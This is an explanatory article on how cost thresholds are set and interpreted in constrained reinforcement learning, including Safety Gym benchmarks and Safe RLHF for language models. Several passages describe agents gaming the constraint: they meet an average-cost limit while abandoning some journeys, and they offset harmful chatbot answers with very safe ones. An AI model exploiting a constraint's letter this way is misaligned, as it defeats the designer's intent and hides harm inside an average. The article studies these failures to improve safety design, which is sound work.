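# Choosing cost thresholds for rules in constrained reinforcement learning

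## How a rule becomes a cost and a threshold

Constrained reinforcement learning trains software agents to do a task well while keeping to rules that their designers state separately from the task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The constrained version adds a second number, the cost, which the agent incurs whenever it breaks a rule. It also sets a cost threshold, which is the most total cost the agent may accumulate on average. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, list applications in electric grids, networking, robotics and finance.

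The idea predates modern machine learning. In *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, Beutler and Ross (1985) had in mind computer and communication systems, whose operators want high throughput but also a firm limit on, say, how often the system crashes. Safety researchers later adopted the framework. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed it as the standard way to give safety requirements to a learning agent, arguing that "what to do" and "what not to do" are different kinds of instruction and belong in different functions.

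### The constrained Markov decision process

The formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which builds on an ordinary Markov decision process. The ordinary process consists of a set of environment states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a way of choosing the starting state, and a reward for each step. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each available action in each state. The expected total reward of a policy π is called its expected return, J_r(π).

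A CMDP adds a cost function, which attaches a number to each step just as the reward function does. Summing it in the same way gives the policy's expected cost, J_c(π). The last ingredient is the threshold d. The problem is then:

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

A policy that meets the condition is feasible. A problem can have several rules, each with its own cost function and threshold, though Ray and colleagues combine them into one cost in their experiments.

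Papers differ in how they add up costs. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a discounted sum, in which later steps count for less. Ray and colleagues add up the raw costs of one episode of 1,000 steps, while Beutler and Ross take the average cost per step over an indefinitely long run. The threshold has to be in the same units as the total or average it limits, so a value chosen under one convention doesn't apply under another. Some authors instead write the constraint as a quantity that must reach at least some level, which is mathematically the same with the signs reversed.

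In Safety Gym, for example, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray and colleagues released with their paper, a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while staying out of marked hazard areas and away from fragile vases. By default the cost on a step is 1 if the robot has done something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The software supplies these costs but no threshold. Ray and colleagues call the threshold "a human-selected hyperparameter", meaning a setting that someone fixes before training starts. They chose 25 for all their own constrained runs.

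### A delivery robot with three routes

A much smaller example is enough to see what the threshold does. A delivery robot makes repeated trips across a town, and its operator has a rule that it must not cross a pedestrian zone. The cost counts crossings per trip. There are three routes:

| Route | Return per trip | Cost per trip (crossings) |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | 4 | 0 |
| Footpath | 8 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 10 | 5 |

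With a threshold of 5 or more, the robot may take the shortcut every time. With a threshold of exactly 1, its best option is the footpath, and with a threshold of 0, it may take only the detour.

No route has a cost of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.5 limits the expected cost, so the robot can meet it exactly by tossing a fair coin before each trip to choose between the detour and the footpath. Its expected cost is then 0.5 and its expected return is 6. If it picks the footpath with probability p, the expected cost is p and the expected return is 4 + 4p, so by varying p the robot can reach every point on the straight line between the two routes. Mixing the footpath and the shortcut works the same way, and an equal mix gives an expected cost of 3 and an expected return of 9. The robot can also mix the detour and the shortcut, but this gives a lower return than it could get at the same expected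 cost by using the footpath. For example, taking the shortcut on one trip in five and the detour on the rest has an expected cost of 1 and an expected return of 5.2, while the footpath has a return of 8 at the same cost.

The return–cost curve, V(d), shows the best achievable return at each threshold d. For the robot, the return is 4 at d = 0 and rises by 4 per extra permitted crossing until d = 1. The curve bends there, and the return rises by only 0.5 per extra crossing until it reaches 10 at d = 5. Beyond 5 the curve is flat because the robot is already taking the route it would choose if there were no rule. The curve doesn't extend below 0 because no route has a negative number of crossings.

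The curve never bends upwards, and Paternain and colleagues prove this for discounted problems in general. Their proof is a more careful version of the coin toss. They describe a policy by its occupation measure, which is the discounted share of time the policy spends on each combination of state and action. Expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, and any proportion, there is a third policy whose shares are the average of theirs in that proportion, so its return and cost are the same average of their returns and costs. Averaging the best policies at two thresholds therefore gives a policy that is feasible at the same average of the thresholds, and V there is at least as high as that policy's return. So the curve lies on or above every straight line between two of its points, which means it is concave.

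An agent can follow the blend without remembering which policy it is supposed to be using. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that the agent can choose each action in each state with a probability equal to the blend's share for that state and action divided by its share for the state. Under the assumptions of Beutler and Ross, the best policy with one constraint is either a single deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, or a biased coin toss between two such policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the general result that, with K constraints, the best policy blends at most K + 1 deterministic policies.

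A two-state example in the blog post shows how much randomness can matter. The agent starts on the left or the right, and only the next step counts. On the right it can only stay, which earns 1 on both the main score and the constrained score. On the left it can stay, which earns 0 on both, or move right, which earns +1 on the main score and −1 on the constrained score. The constrained score must average at least zero. If the agent starts on the left three times in four, always moving breaks the constraint, and never moving gives an average main score of 0.25. Moving with probability one third meets the constraint exactly and doubles the average main score to 0.5.

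There are still decent reasons not to choose the route by coin flip. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* acknowledges that randomisation is hard to justify where people will ask for accountability or an explanation, as in autonomous driving. If an operator insists that the robot always take the same route, the curve becomes a step function, with a return of 4 for thresholds below 1, 8 for thresholds from 1 up to but not including 5, and 10 for thresholds of 5 or above. Requiring a deterministic policy also makes the general problem harder to compute. The same post shows that even checking whether a deterministic policy can meet a set of constraints is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly on every large problem.

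### The alternative: a fixed penalty

A designer could skip the threshold and subtract a penalty from the reward. The agent then maximises J_r(π) − w·J_c(π), where the penalty coefficient w is the fixed amount of reward subtracted per unit of cost. This popular approach is convenient because it produces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with one reward, so any standard algorithm applies.

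The detour now scores 4, the footpath 8 − w and the shortcut 10 − 5w. The shortcut scores highest when w is below 0.5, the footpath when w is between 0.5 and 4, and the detour when w is above 4. Raising the penalty from 0.6 to 3.9 therefore doesn't change the robot's route, while raising it from 3.9 to 4.1 halves the return and removes every crossing. An operator who would accept one crossing every two trips can't get that rate by choosing w. Every value gives too many crossings or none, except w = 4 exactly, where the detour and the footpath tie and any mixture of the two scores the same.

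With three routes on paper, the operator can work out where the switches lie, but in a real environment nobody knows the table in advance. Ray and colleagues' first complaint about fixed penalties is that the operator cannot find the right coefficient for a desired level of safety without running the learning algorithm and checking the result. Too small a penalty gives unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may keep the agent from learning anything useful. Paternain and colleagues say that, even for an expert, tuning the coefficients "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself". Ray and colleagues' second complaint is that a fixed coefficient, even one that produces safe behaviour at the end, does not address a requirement that the agent also behave safely while it is learning.

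### Letting the algorithm find the penalty

The most common way to solve the constrained problem keeps the penalty but has the algorithm adjust it. The penalty coefficient becomes a variable, λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and the designer supplies d in its place. The two go into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

The bracket is the amount by which the policy overshoots the threshold. The problem is to maximise L over policies while an imaginary opponent picks λ ≥ 0 to make L as small as possible:

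max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

If the policy exceeds the threshold, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower the score without limit by increasing λ. If the policy stays strictly below the threshold, the bracket is negative, so any positive λ would raise the score. The opponent's best choice is then λ = 0, which leaves the plain return. If the policy is exactly at the threshold, the bracket is zero, and the score is the plain return for any λ. The best policy in this game is therefore the feasible policy with the highest return, which is also the solution to the original problem.

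Algorithms usually work in the opposite order. They find the best policy for a given λ, then look for the λ that minimizes the best score. For the robot with d = 0.5, the detour scores 4 + 0.5λ, the footpath 8 − 0.5λ and the shortcut 10 − 4.5λ. The highest of the three is 10 when λ = 0, falls to 6 when λ = 4, and rises after that. This minimum equals V(0.5), the return from the fair coin.

In optimisation generally, swapping the order like this gives only an upper bound on the right answer, and the difference between the two is called the duality gap. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap is zero in constrained reinforcement learning, and the main step in their proof is to show that the return–cost curve is concave. They assume bounded rewards and strict feasibility, which means that some policy has a cost strictly below the threshold. Altman (1998) had already studied the Lagrangian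 approach for total expected cost in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* and also found no gap.

To find the right λ, the algorithm runs the current policy, measures its cost, and applies the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)),

where η is a small positive step size. In words: if the policy has cost more than the threshold allows, raise the penalty in proportion to the excess; if it has cost less, lower the penalty, but never below zero. The direction is reliable because, as Beutler and Ross prove in their setting, the cost of the best policy never goes up when λ does.

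Suppose the robot starts with λ = 0, and the update uses d = 0.5 and η = 0.2. The robot first takes the shortcut, which has a cost of 5, so λ rises by 0.2 × 4.5 to 0.9. At that penalty the footpath is best, but its cost is still 0.5 above the threshold. λ therefore rises by 0.1 per update for 31 updates, until it reaches 4, where the footpath and the detour tie. If the robot takes the footpath once more, λ rises to 4.1 and the detour becomes best. The detour's cost is 0.5 below the threshold, so λ drops back to 4. From then on the robot alternates between the two routes, averaging half a crossing and a return of 6 per trip.

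The robot's average behavior is right, but at any given moment it is taking either the footpath or the detour, and neither is the right policy. If someone stops training and deploys the current policy, there is a 50% chance that it breaks the threshold. Knowing the optimal multiplier doesn't help, because at λ = 4 the fair coin ties for the highest score with the footpath, the detour and every other mixture of the two.

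*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) centres on this difficulty. In its example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing at random with equal odds at every step solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. No fixed weighting of the rewards reliably produces that behaviour. Suppose a step at the base is worth 1 and a step in either region is worth *w*. If *w* is above 1, the agent does best to settle in one region for good. If *w* is below 1, it does best to return to the base every second step, which leaves half its time for the two regions when the constraints require two thirds. If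 *w* is exactly 1, all behaviour scores the same.

This is compatible with the result from Paternain and colleagues that weights and thresholds trace out the same set of best trade-offs. Every point on the curve is optimal for some weight, but all the points on a straight stretch are optimal for the same weight, so a learner trained only on the weighted score can't tell them apart. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by continuing to update λ after training and giving its current value to the policy as an extra input. Assuming strict feasibility and some technical conditions, they prove that the long-run averages then meet every requirement with probability one, and that the expected reward falls short of the best possible by an amount that shrinks as the step size does.

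In practice the algorithm updates λ before the policy is fully optimized. Spoor and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the policy changes quickly and λ slowly. Rawat gives a small simulated example with a known exact solution. A factory chooses how much to produce and whether to use dirty or clean energy, under a threshold of 31.35 on its discounted carbon emissions. Without the constraint, the policy learned by a standard algorithm emits about 99 and earns about 258. With the multiplier update, λ rises from zero and settles near 1.40, compared with an exact value of 1.20. The learned policy then emits about 28.4 and earns about 178, while the optimal policy emits the full 31.35 allowed and earns 186.4. Some of the shortfall in return comes from cutting the simulated runs short. The learned policy is also deterministic, whereas the optimal policy chooses randomly between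 dirty and clean energy in one state.

The optimal multiplier is also the rate at which return would rise if slightly more cost were permitted. This formulation takes the threshold d as given. It doesn't specify who should choose d or on what evidence, how much protection a threshold such as 0.5 crossings per trip gives people in the pedestrian zone, or how much the robot's behaviour would change if d were slightly different. It also leaves open what the algorithm does when no policy can meet the threshold, and whether an operator who means "never" can set d to zero.

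## What the number does and does not say

A threshold of 0.5 crossings per trip is fairly easy to interpret, because the robot's cost is a count and a trip is a natural unit. Most thresholds are harder to interpret, because the same number can correspond to a careful agent or a reckless one, depending on how the designer adds up the costs and whether the limit applies to an average, a probability or every episode.

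### Steps, episodes and discounts

Safety Gym episodes last 1,000 steps, so an agent that exactly meets the threshold of 25 is unsafe on 2.5% of its steps on average. With 500-step episodes and the same threshold, the agent could be unsafe on 5% of its steps. To judge a whole training run, Ray and colleagues divide the total cost by the total number of steps, multiply this cost rate by the average episode length, and compare the result with the threshold d.

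Discounting changes the number much more. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first step has a weight of 1, the next 0.99, the one after that 0.99², and so on. Over 1,000 steps these weights add up to almost exactly 100, so a steady rate of 0.025 violations per step gives a discounted cost of 2.5. Under the average-cost convention, the same behaviour has a cost of 0.025. A programmer who copies a threshold of 25 into code that discounts costs has permitted a steady violation rate of 25%, or 250 unsafe steps per episode.

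These conversions hold only if the violations are spread evenly over the episode. With a discounted threshold of 2.5, an agent that breaks the rule on its first three steps fails, because its cost is already 2.97. An agent that follows the rule for 367 steps and then breaks it on all of the remaining 633 has a discounted cost just under 2.5, so it passes. Discounting is harder to justify for costs than for rewards that are worth more when they come sooner, since hitting a pedestrian seems just as serious in the tenth minute of a trip as in the first.

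Multiplying the cost and the threshold by the same factor doesn't change which policies are feasible. If the operator logs each crossing as 10 instead of 1 and raises the threshold from 0.5 to 5, the same policies satisfy the constraint. So, Ge and Fan (2024) note in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* that uniform scaling leaves the solution of a constrained problem unchanged. Scaling can still affect the learning algorithm, though. In this example, the multiplier update uses an excess ten times as large, and each unit of λ subtracts ten times as much reward per crossing, so with the same step size the effective penalty changes 100 times as fast.

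A count of unsafe steps also leaves out how the steps are grouped. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) show two paths through a forbidden zone that have similar total costs. The agent spends eight consecutive steps inside the zone on one path, but never more than three in a row on the other. They argue that a long violation is usually worse than several brief ones, and they propose reporting the longest unbroken run of costly steps as a share of the episode. A designer who agrees could instead change the cost function, for example by assigning a higher cost to each further step in the zone, but would then need a new threshold too.

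### Averages, probabilities and worst cases

The standard constraint limits an average over episodes. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, spell out that such a limit does not guarantee that every individual run stays below d. There are several other things a designer could limit:

- the probability that an episode's total cost reaches some level;
- the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst tenth;
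- the realised cost, meaning the cost that actually occurs on each occasion;
- the expected cost in each state separately.

Four ways of running the delivery robot show how much the choice matters:

| Policy | Return | Expected crossings | Trips with any crossing | Average crossings in the worst tenth of trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour on half of trips, footpath on half | 6 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
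| Detour on nine trips in ten, shortcut on one | 4.6 | 0.5 | 10% | 5 |
| Footpath always | 8 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Footpath on half of trips, shortcut on half | 9 | 3 | 100% | 5 |

The top two policies have the same expected cost, but one causes crossings on five times as many trips, while the other's bad trips are far worse. An expected-cost limit does not distinguish between them, so the robot picks the one with the higher return.

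A limit on the probability of a violation does not restrict further crossings on a trip that already counts as a violation. Suppose the operator allows crossings on at most 10% of trips. The best policy is then to take the shortcut on those trips, with a return of 4.6, because the footpath would give only 4.4. By contrast, a CVaR limit of 1 on the worst tenth of trips prevents the robot from taking the shortcut regularly, but lets it take the footpath, and so make a crossing, on every trip.

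#### Converting one kind of limit into another

An expected-cost limit does give some protection against bad episodes if costs are non-negative. Markov's inequality says that, for a non-negative total cost C and any positive level a,

P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C] / a.

If more than a fraction E[C]/a of episodes had a cost of at least a, those episodes alone would raise the average above E[C].

With unit costs and no discounting, any episode with a violation has a cost of at least 1, so a threshold of 0.01 caps the share of violating episodes at 1%. A threshold of 25 doesn't cap that share, because the same calculation gives 2,500%. It does guarantee that at most 25% of episodes have 100 or more violations. An agent can reach that bound by following the rule in three episodes out of four and breaking it 100 times in the fourth. If all the violations fall in the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost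 of those episodes can be as high as 250.

Discounting weakens even the strict threshold. At a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 460 counts for slightly less than 0.01. An agent could break the rule once per episode at step 460 or later and still meet a discounted threshold of 0.01.

Limiting the share of episodes with violations doesn't ensure a low expected cost either. A 1% limit allows an expected cost of up to 10, because an agent that breaks the rule in one episode out of 100 might do so on all 1,000 steps. If a CVaR limit keeps the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes at or below k, then at most a tenth of episodes can exceed k, and the overall average can't exceed k either. But the designer has to choose two numbers, the size of the tail and the limit on its average cost.

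Eckel and colleagues report both kinds of figure for a simulated task in which an agent is drawn towards the centre of a forbidden circle and the cost limit is 5. At one difficulty level, Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm that recalculates its penalty at every update, finished with an average cost of 4.94, just under the limit, but the worst half of its episodes averaged 6.35. Both figures are averages over only three training runs, so they are better as an illustration than as a measurement of the algorithm.

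#### Limits on what actually happens

For some decisions an average is clearly the wrong thing to limit. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, consider a doctor who chooses a dose for each patient, where a higher dose increases the benefit, the toxicity and the unpredictability of both. They require P(C ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ for every patient, where C is the toxicity that actually occurs, τ is the limit and δ is the tolerated probability of exceeding it. If g is the strength of the response to the dose, on a scale from 0 to 1, a sufficient condition is

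g × (m + κ√(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ τ,

where m is the expected toxicity at full dose and κ measures how noisy the outcome is.

Suppose the response is proportional to the dose, with m = 1, κ = 0.5 and τ = 0.8. A limit on expected toxicity permits 80% of the full dose, but if the noise is symmetric, half of the patients who receive that dose will exceed the limit. Requiring 95% of outcomes to stay within the limit reduces the permitted dose to about 36%. Some of this reduction is due to not knowing the shape of the noise. If the doctor knew that it followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, a dose of about 44% would meet the requirement. The permitted dose can therefore differ by a factor of two, depending on whether "toxicity of at most 0.8" applies to the expected value or to 95% of outcomes.

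Papers also use the phrase "with high probability" in a different sense, to describe whether learning goes well. Vignola and colleagues train an agent that has to stay within its limit during learning, and they check each policy against several plausible models of the environment. They guarantee that, with high probability over the learning process, every policy the agent tries has an expected cost of at most d. Even when every policy meets this limit, the cost of an individual episode can exceed d. Dragazis and Pacchiano use separate probabilities for noisy outcomes and for errors in what the algorithm has learned.

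Vignola and colleagues also point out that an expected cost is an average over infinitely many runs, so experimenters can only estimate it. This matters most for strict thresholds. Suppose the limit is 0.01 crossings per trip and the robot crosses on 2% of trips, twice the permitted rate. A test of 100 trips will still show no crossings about 13% of the time.

#### Limits in each state

Ray and colleagues also mention limiting the expected cost of the next action separately in every state. A limit of 0.025 in each state implies an expected total of at most 25 over 1,000 steps, but an agent can meet the total without meeting the limit in each state. For example, it could drive safely everywhere except in one narrow passage, where it always breaks the rule. A per-state limit would protect people who live beside the passage, but the overall limit would not.

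### What an average allows the agent to pool

The passage is an example of pooling, where a policy can behave badly in one place without exceeding the threshold because it behaves well in another. Expected-cost limits allow pooling across trips, starting states and rules.

The most familiar issue is that the threshold limits the average number of crossings across trips. With d = 3, the delivery robot's best policy is an equal mix of footpath and shortcut. Half of its trips have one crossing and half have five, so an operator who took 3 as the maximum for each trip would be wrong half the time. To keep every trip to at most three crossings, the robot has to always take the footpath, which lowers its return from 9 to 8.

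Researchers can pool costs in the same way when they report results. In the experiment by Eckel and colleagues, an algorithm called WCSAC, which aims to control the worst half of outcomes, had an average cost of 3.49 on the same task, well under the limit of 5. But that average combined training runs in which the agent ignored the forbidden zone with runs in which it settled for a cost of zero, so the failed runs don't show in it. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their cost rate has a similar weakness, since a training run that swings between very safe and very unsafe behaviour can have the same rate as a steady one.

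#### Pooling across starting states

So and colleagues give a neat example of pooling across starting points. An agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability and must reach a goal at the lowest cost. The options are:

| Start | Action | Outcome | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | Reaches a goal | 10 | 10 |
| A | Right | Reaches another goal | 20 | 20 |
| B | Left | Reaches a goal | 20 | 30 |
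| B | Right | Never reaches a goal | 0 | 0 |

The designer wants the agent to go left from both states. This always reaches a goal, and the average cost is 20. It therefore seems natural to set the threshold to 20 and let the agent maximise reward. The agent then finds something it likes better. From A it always goes right, which uses up an extra 10 units of cost and earns an extra 10 of reward. That leaves enough room under the threshold to go left from B only two times in three. Its average reward is about 16.7, compared with 15 for the intended policy, and its average cost is still exactly 20. (The paper prints a reward of 23.33, but its own figures give 16.67, which leads to the same conclusion.)

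The agent has met the threshold, but a third of the journeys from B now fail. Separate thresholds of 10 for journeys from A and 30 for journeys from B give the intended policy. But to choose them, the designer has to know the lowest cost of reaching a goal from each state, which is usually what the agent was supposed to find out. A method by So and colleagues avoids this problem by searching for the smallest workable threshold for each starting state.

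Part of the problem in this example is that the reward is higher for the high-cost goal at A, even though the designer doesn't prefer that goal. But pooling can be a problem even when the reward is sensible. Suppose the delivery robot works from two depots, each with its own pedestrian zone, and makes half of its trips from each. With a threshold of 0.5, it can take the footpath on every trip from one depot and the detour on every trip from the other. The average return is 6, the same as if it tossed a coin before each trip, so the formulation doesn't favour sharing the crossings between the two neighbourhoods.

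#### Pooling across rules

At every step, Safety Gym provides a separate cost for each kind of hazard and an aggregate cost. The aggregate is either the sum of the separate costs or an indicator that is 1 if anything unsafe happened and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues used the indicator in their experiments.

Having one combined cost makes algorithms easier to compare, but the threshold of 25 no longer sets a separate limit for each kind of violation. A robot might reach 25 entirely by spending steps in a marked danger area, or entirely by knocking into vases. Because each step adds at most 1 to the combined cost, a robot already in a danger area can also hit a vase at no additional cost, which would not be possible if the separate costs were summed.

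Suppose the delivery robot has a second rule against scraping parked cars, and the operator would accept an average of one crossing and one scrape per trip. A combined threshold of 2 would also permit two scrapes and no crossings, because avoiding every crossing leaves room for an extra scrape. Giving scrapes more weight would change how many crossings a scrape is worth, but only separate thresholds would keep the agent from trading one for the other.

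### When the cost can be negative

So far every cost has been zero or more, so an agent can avoid costs by following a rule but can't offset them by behaving especially well. A threshold of zero then means that the agent must never break the rule. Neither point holds for an influential method of training language models, which allows negative costs.

The usual way to train a chatbot to give answers people like is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each answer safe or unsafe using 14 categories of harm. A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learned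 from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.

The labels give the scale a zero. Rankings only order answers by how harmful they are, so adding 100 to every cost would fit them equally well. Dai and colleagues therefore train the cost model to give harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. They treat σ(C) = 1/(1 + e^(−C)) as the probability that an answer with cost C is harmful. A cost of 5 corresponds to a probability of about 99.3%, and a cost of −10 to about 0.005%.

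The original goal was a cost of C ≤ 0 for every answer to every prompt. This is difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning, so the method limits the average cost instead. The constraint is E[C] + d ≤ 0, where the designer chooses d. The average cost may be at most −d, so a larger d is stricter. Later papers describe the same method with the opposite sign. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), for example, writes the constraint as E[C] ≤ d, so a larger d is looser. Anyone who reuses a value of d from another paper has to check which sign convention that paper follows.

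#### Very safe answers can pay for harmful ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting problem "safety compensation". In its example, a model answers one prompt with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful. At those costs, the model could answer two of every three prompts harmfully and still average exactly zero. Markov's inequality can't be used to bound the share of harmful answers here, because it applies only to non-negative costs.

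The scale makes this worse. Lowering an answer's cost from −10 to −15 barely changes its estimated probability of harm, which was already near zero, while lowering another answer's cost from 5 to 0 reduces that probability from 99% to 50%. The constraint treats these changes as equal because both lower the total cost by 5.

The method still made its model much safer. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, for three rounds and added prompts from people who were trying to provoke harmful answers. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that human annotators considered harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This is good evidence that limiting the average cost can be useful in training, but it doesn't make the threshold a limit on the rate of harm. The costs also come from an imperfect model. The combined version that they used for evaluation correctly classified about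 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe.

Peng and colleagues' solution, RePO, replaces every negative cost with zero before averaging. The costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5, so the model no longer passes. During training, RePO rewards safe answers only for being helpful and penalizes unsafe ones. The penalty grows while unsafe answers keep appearing, up to a cap, and never shrinks. Because the rectified costs are never negative, Markov's inequality applies again.

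They compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models:

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Safe RLHF result for Llama3.2-3B is the clearest case of compensation. Its average cost is far below zero, but the same cost model classifies 23% of its answers as harmful. The comparison with RePO is harder to interpret because RePO also has a lower average cost on both models, so some of its advantage may come from being safer overall rather than from a better distribution of safety. The cost model used for scoring also guided the training. GPT-4's judgments also favor RePO, but they cover a different set of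 prompts, so the last two columns are not directly comparable.

Another of their experiments isolates the problem better. They started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the average-cost constraint did not make the model safer, as expected when the constraint is already satisfied. The number of unsafe answers fell when they trained with rectified costs instead.

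More recent work has changed the constraint in other ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and adds a probabilistic one. This addresses the risk that training fails to satisfy the constraint, but not the harmful answers that a satisfied constraint can still allow. A 2026 method called RAD does more to address those answers. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), it constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, so a designer who uses it has to decide which distributions are acceptable, whereas a designer using Safe RLHF only has to choose a single number.

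## Who sets thresholds, and on what grounds

Someone has to choose the cost threshold d before training starts, and Ray and colleagues leave that choice to "the human designer of the system". They treat the form of the limit, such as a cap on the average cost over episodes or on the cost of the worst ones, as part of the algorithm.

The same researchers describe this as an advantage in *Safety Gym* (2019), the OpenAI blog post that announced the software. They imagine a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate. As they put it, "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs". They also want the car's driving to match traffic safety standards, but they don't name a standard, suggest a collision rate or say who should choose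 it.

In published experiments, the researcher testing the algorithm usually sets the threshold. Simulated robots can't hurt anyone, so the researcher mainly needs a threshold that makes the test informative. An operator working around real pedestrians needs one that keeps them safe, and a threshold chosen for testing may not do that.

### How 25 became a default

Ray and colleagues don't explain why they used the same limit of 25 for every robot, task and difficulty level. The closest they come is a general argument that safety requirements usually have a "saturation point" below which reducing the cost further doesn't make the system usefully safer, and that the threshold corresponds to this point. That would be a good reason for a threshold if someone could show where the point lies. But they don't claim that it lies at 25, and it is hard to see why a robot that spends 25 steps in danger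 areas would be as safe as one that spends five.

Several later benchmarks also used a limit of 25. Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, used it in nine of his 16 simulated environments, although his episodes last between 250 and 1,000 steps, so the permitted cost per step varies fourfold. He used 10 in three environments and 0.2 in the remaining four, where robots collect apples and avoid bombs. He gives no reason for any of these values, but a limit of 25 would have had no effect in those four environments, because an agent trained without any constraint had an average cost of less than 1 per episode. The unconstrained agent exceeded his chosen limits in all 16 environments, by a factor of between 2.5 and 39.

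*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) updates and extends Safety Gym and adds a library of algorithms. It introduces constraints as a way to keep systems within "predefined boundaries and regulatory standards", but its comparisons use a limit of 25, which the main text doesn't connect to any standard. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the documentation for another widely cited library, also reports all its safety results at 25. Users can repeat the benchmark with a script that lists the algorithms, tasks and random seeds but has no line for the threshold. The 25 presumably comes from the default settings, so someone can repeat the whole benchmark without choosing a limit.

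Using the same number everywhere makes papers easier to compare, which is a perfectly good reason for a convention. But it doesn't make the test equally strict everywhere. Ji and colleagues trained an ordinary agent and eight constrained algorithms on each task. Four of their tasks show how much the meaning of 25 varies:

| Task | Unconstrained cost, as a multiple of the limit | Cut needed to reach 25 | Best return within the limit, as a share of the unconstrained return |
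|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot pushes a box | 1.31 | 24% | 53% |
| Simple robot reaches goals | 1.93 | 48% | 72% |
| Wheeled robot presses buttons | 16.09 | 94% | 1% |
| Humanoid runs under a speed limit | 38.42 | 97% | 73% |

The humanoid has to remove almost all of its cost and still keeps nearly three quarters of its return, probably because it only has to run more slowly. The wheeled robot has to make a similar cut but keeps almost none of its return. The algorithms may be partly responsible, since a better one might find a safe way to press the buttons. Either way, a reader can't tell from the number 25 alone whether the limit was lenient or severe.

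The exact limit can also decide which algorithm looks best. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the limit below every agent that meets it, however high its return. For the simple robot on the goal task, OmniSafe reports a return of 20.46 and a cost of 28.84 for Constrained Policy Optimization, and a return of 18.51 and a cost of 22.98 for a method that adjusts λ during training. With a limit of 25, the second method ranks higher. With a limit of 30, the same two agents would both pass, and Constrained Policy Optimization would rank higher because of its return. The costs also have a spread of about 8 in either direction, so a new set of runs could change the ranking even if the limit stayed the same.

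Some papers depart from the usual threshold of 25 per 1,000 steps. *Safe CoR* (2024) reports Safety Gym experiments with a threshold of 0.025 for the goal task and 0.02 for the button task. If these are rates per step, the goal threshold matches the usual one and the button threshold is slightly stricter, at 20 per 1,000 steps. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the threshold to 0 for all the methods it compares against. The stated reason is that the experiments aim for almost-sure safety, meaning that the probability of a violation is zero.

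### A share of what an unconstrained agent does

A researcher can derive a threshold from the task instead of copying one. In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) trained six simulated robots to move as fast as possible under a speed limit. The cost at each step was the robot's speed, rather than a 1 or 0 for whether it broke a rule. They trained an agent without the limit for a million steps, measured its total cost, and set the threshold at 50% of that. In an appendix, they repeated the experiment at 25%, 50% and 75% to check that their algorithm could meet stricter and looser limits.

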